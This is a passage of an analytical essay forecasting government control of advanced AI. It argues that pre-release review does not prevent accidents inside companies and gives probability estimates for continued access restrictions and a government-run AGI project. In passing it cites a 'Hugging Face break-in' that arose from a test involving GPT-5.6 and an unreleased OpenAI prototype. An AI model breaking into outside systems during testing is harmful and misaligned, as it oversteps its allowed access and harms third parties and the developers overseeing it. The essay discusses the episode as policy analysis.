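This kind of control does little about accidents inside companies. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in came only weeks after the government had decided who could use GPT-5.6, one of the models involved. Another was an internal prototype that OpenAI had not released. Reviewing a model before release can't prevent an accident that happens while its developer is still testing it. A government can therefore gain considerable control over a strategic technology without making it much safer, so evidence for the second claim doesn't support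 the first.

The verdict on the second claim depends on what "control" means. The American government is about 85% likely to keep restricting who can use the most capable models, since it did so before the July incident and under a president who dislikes regulation. This part of the verdict would be reversed if the government let companies release several such models worldwide without any review or pressure. There is little sign that it will take over AI development, and the chance of a government-run AGI project by the end of 2028 is perhaps 15%. The clearest evidence that this estimate is too low would be an order putting officials in charge of a company's training runs.
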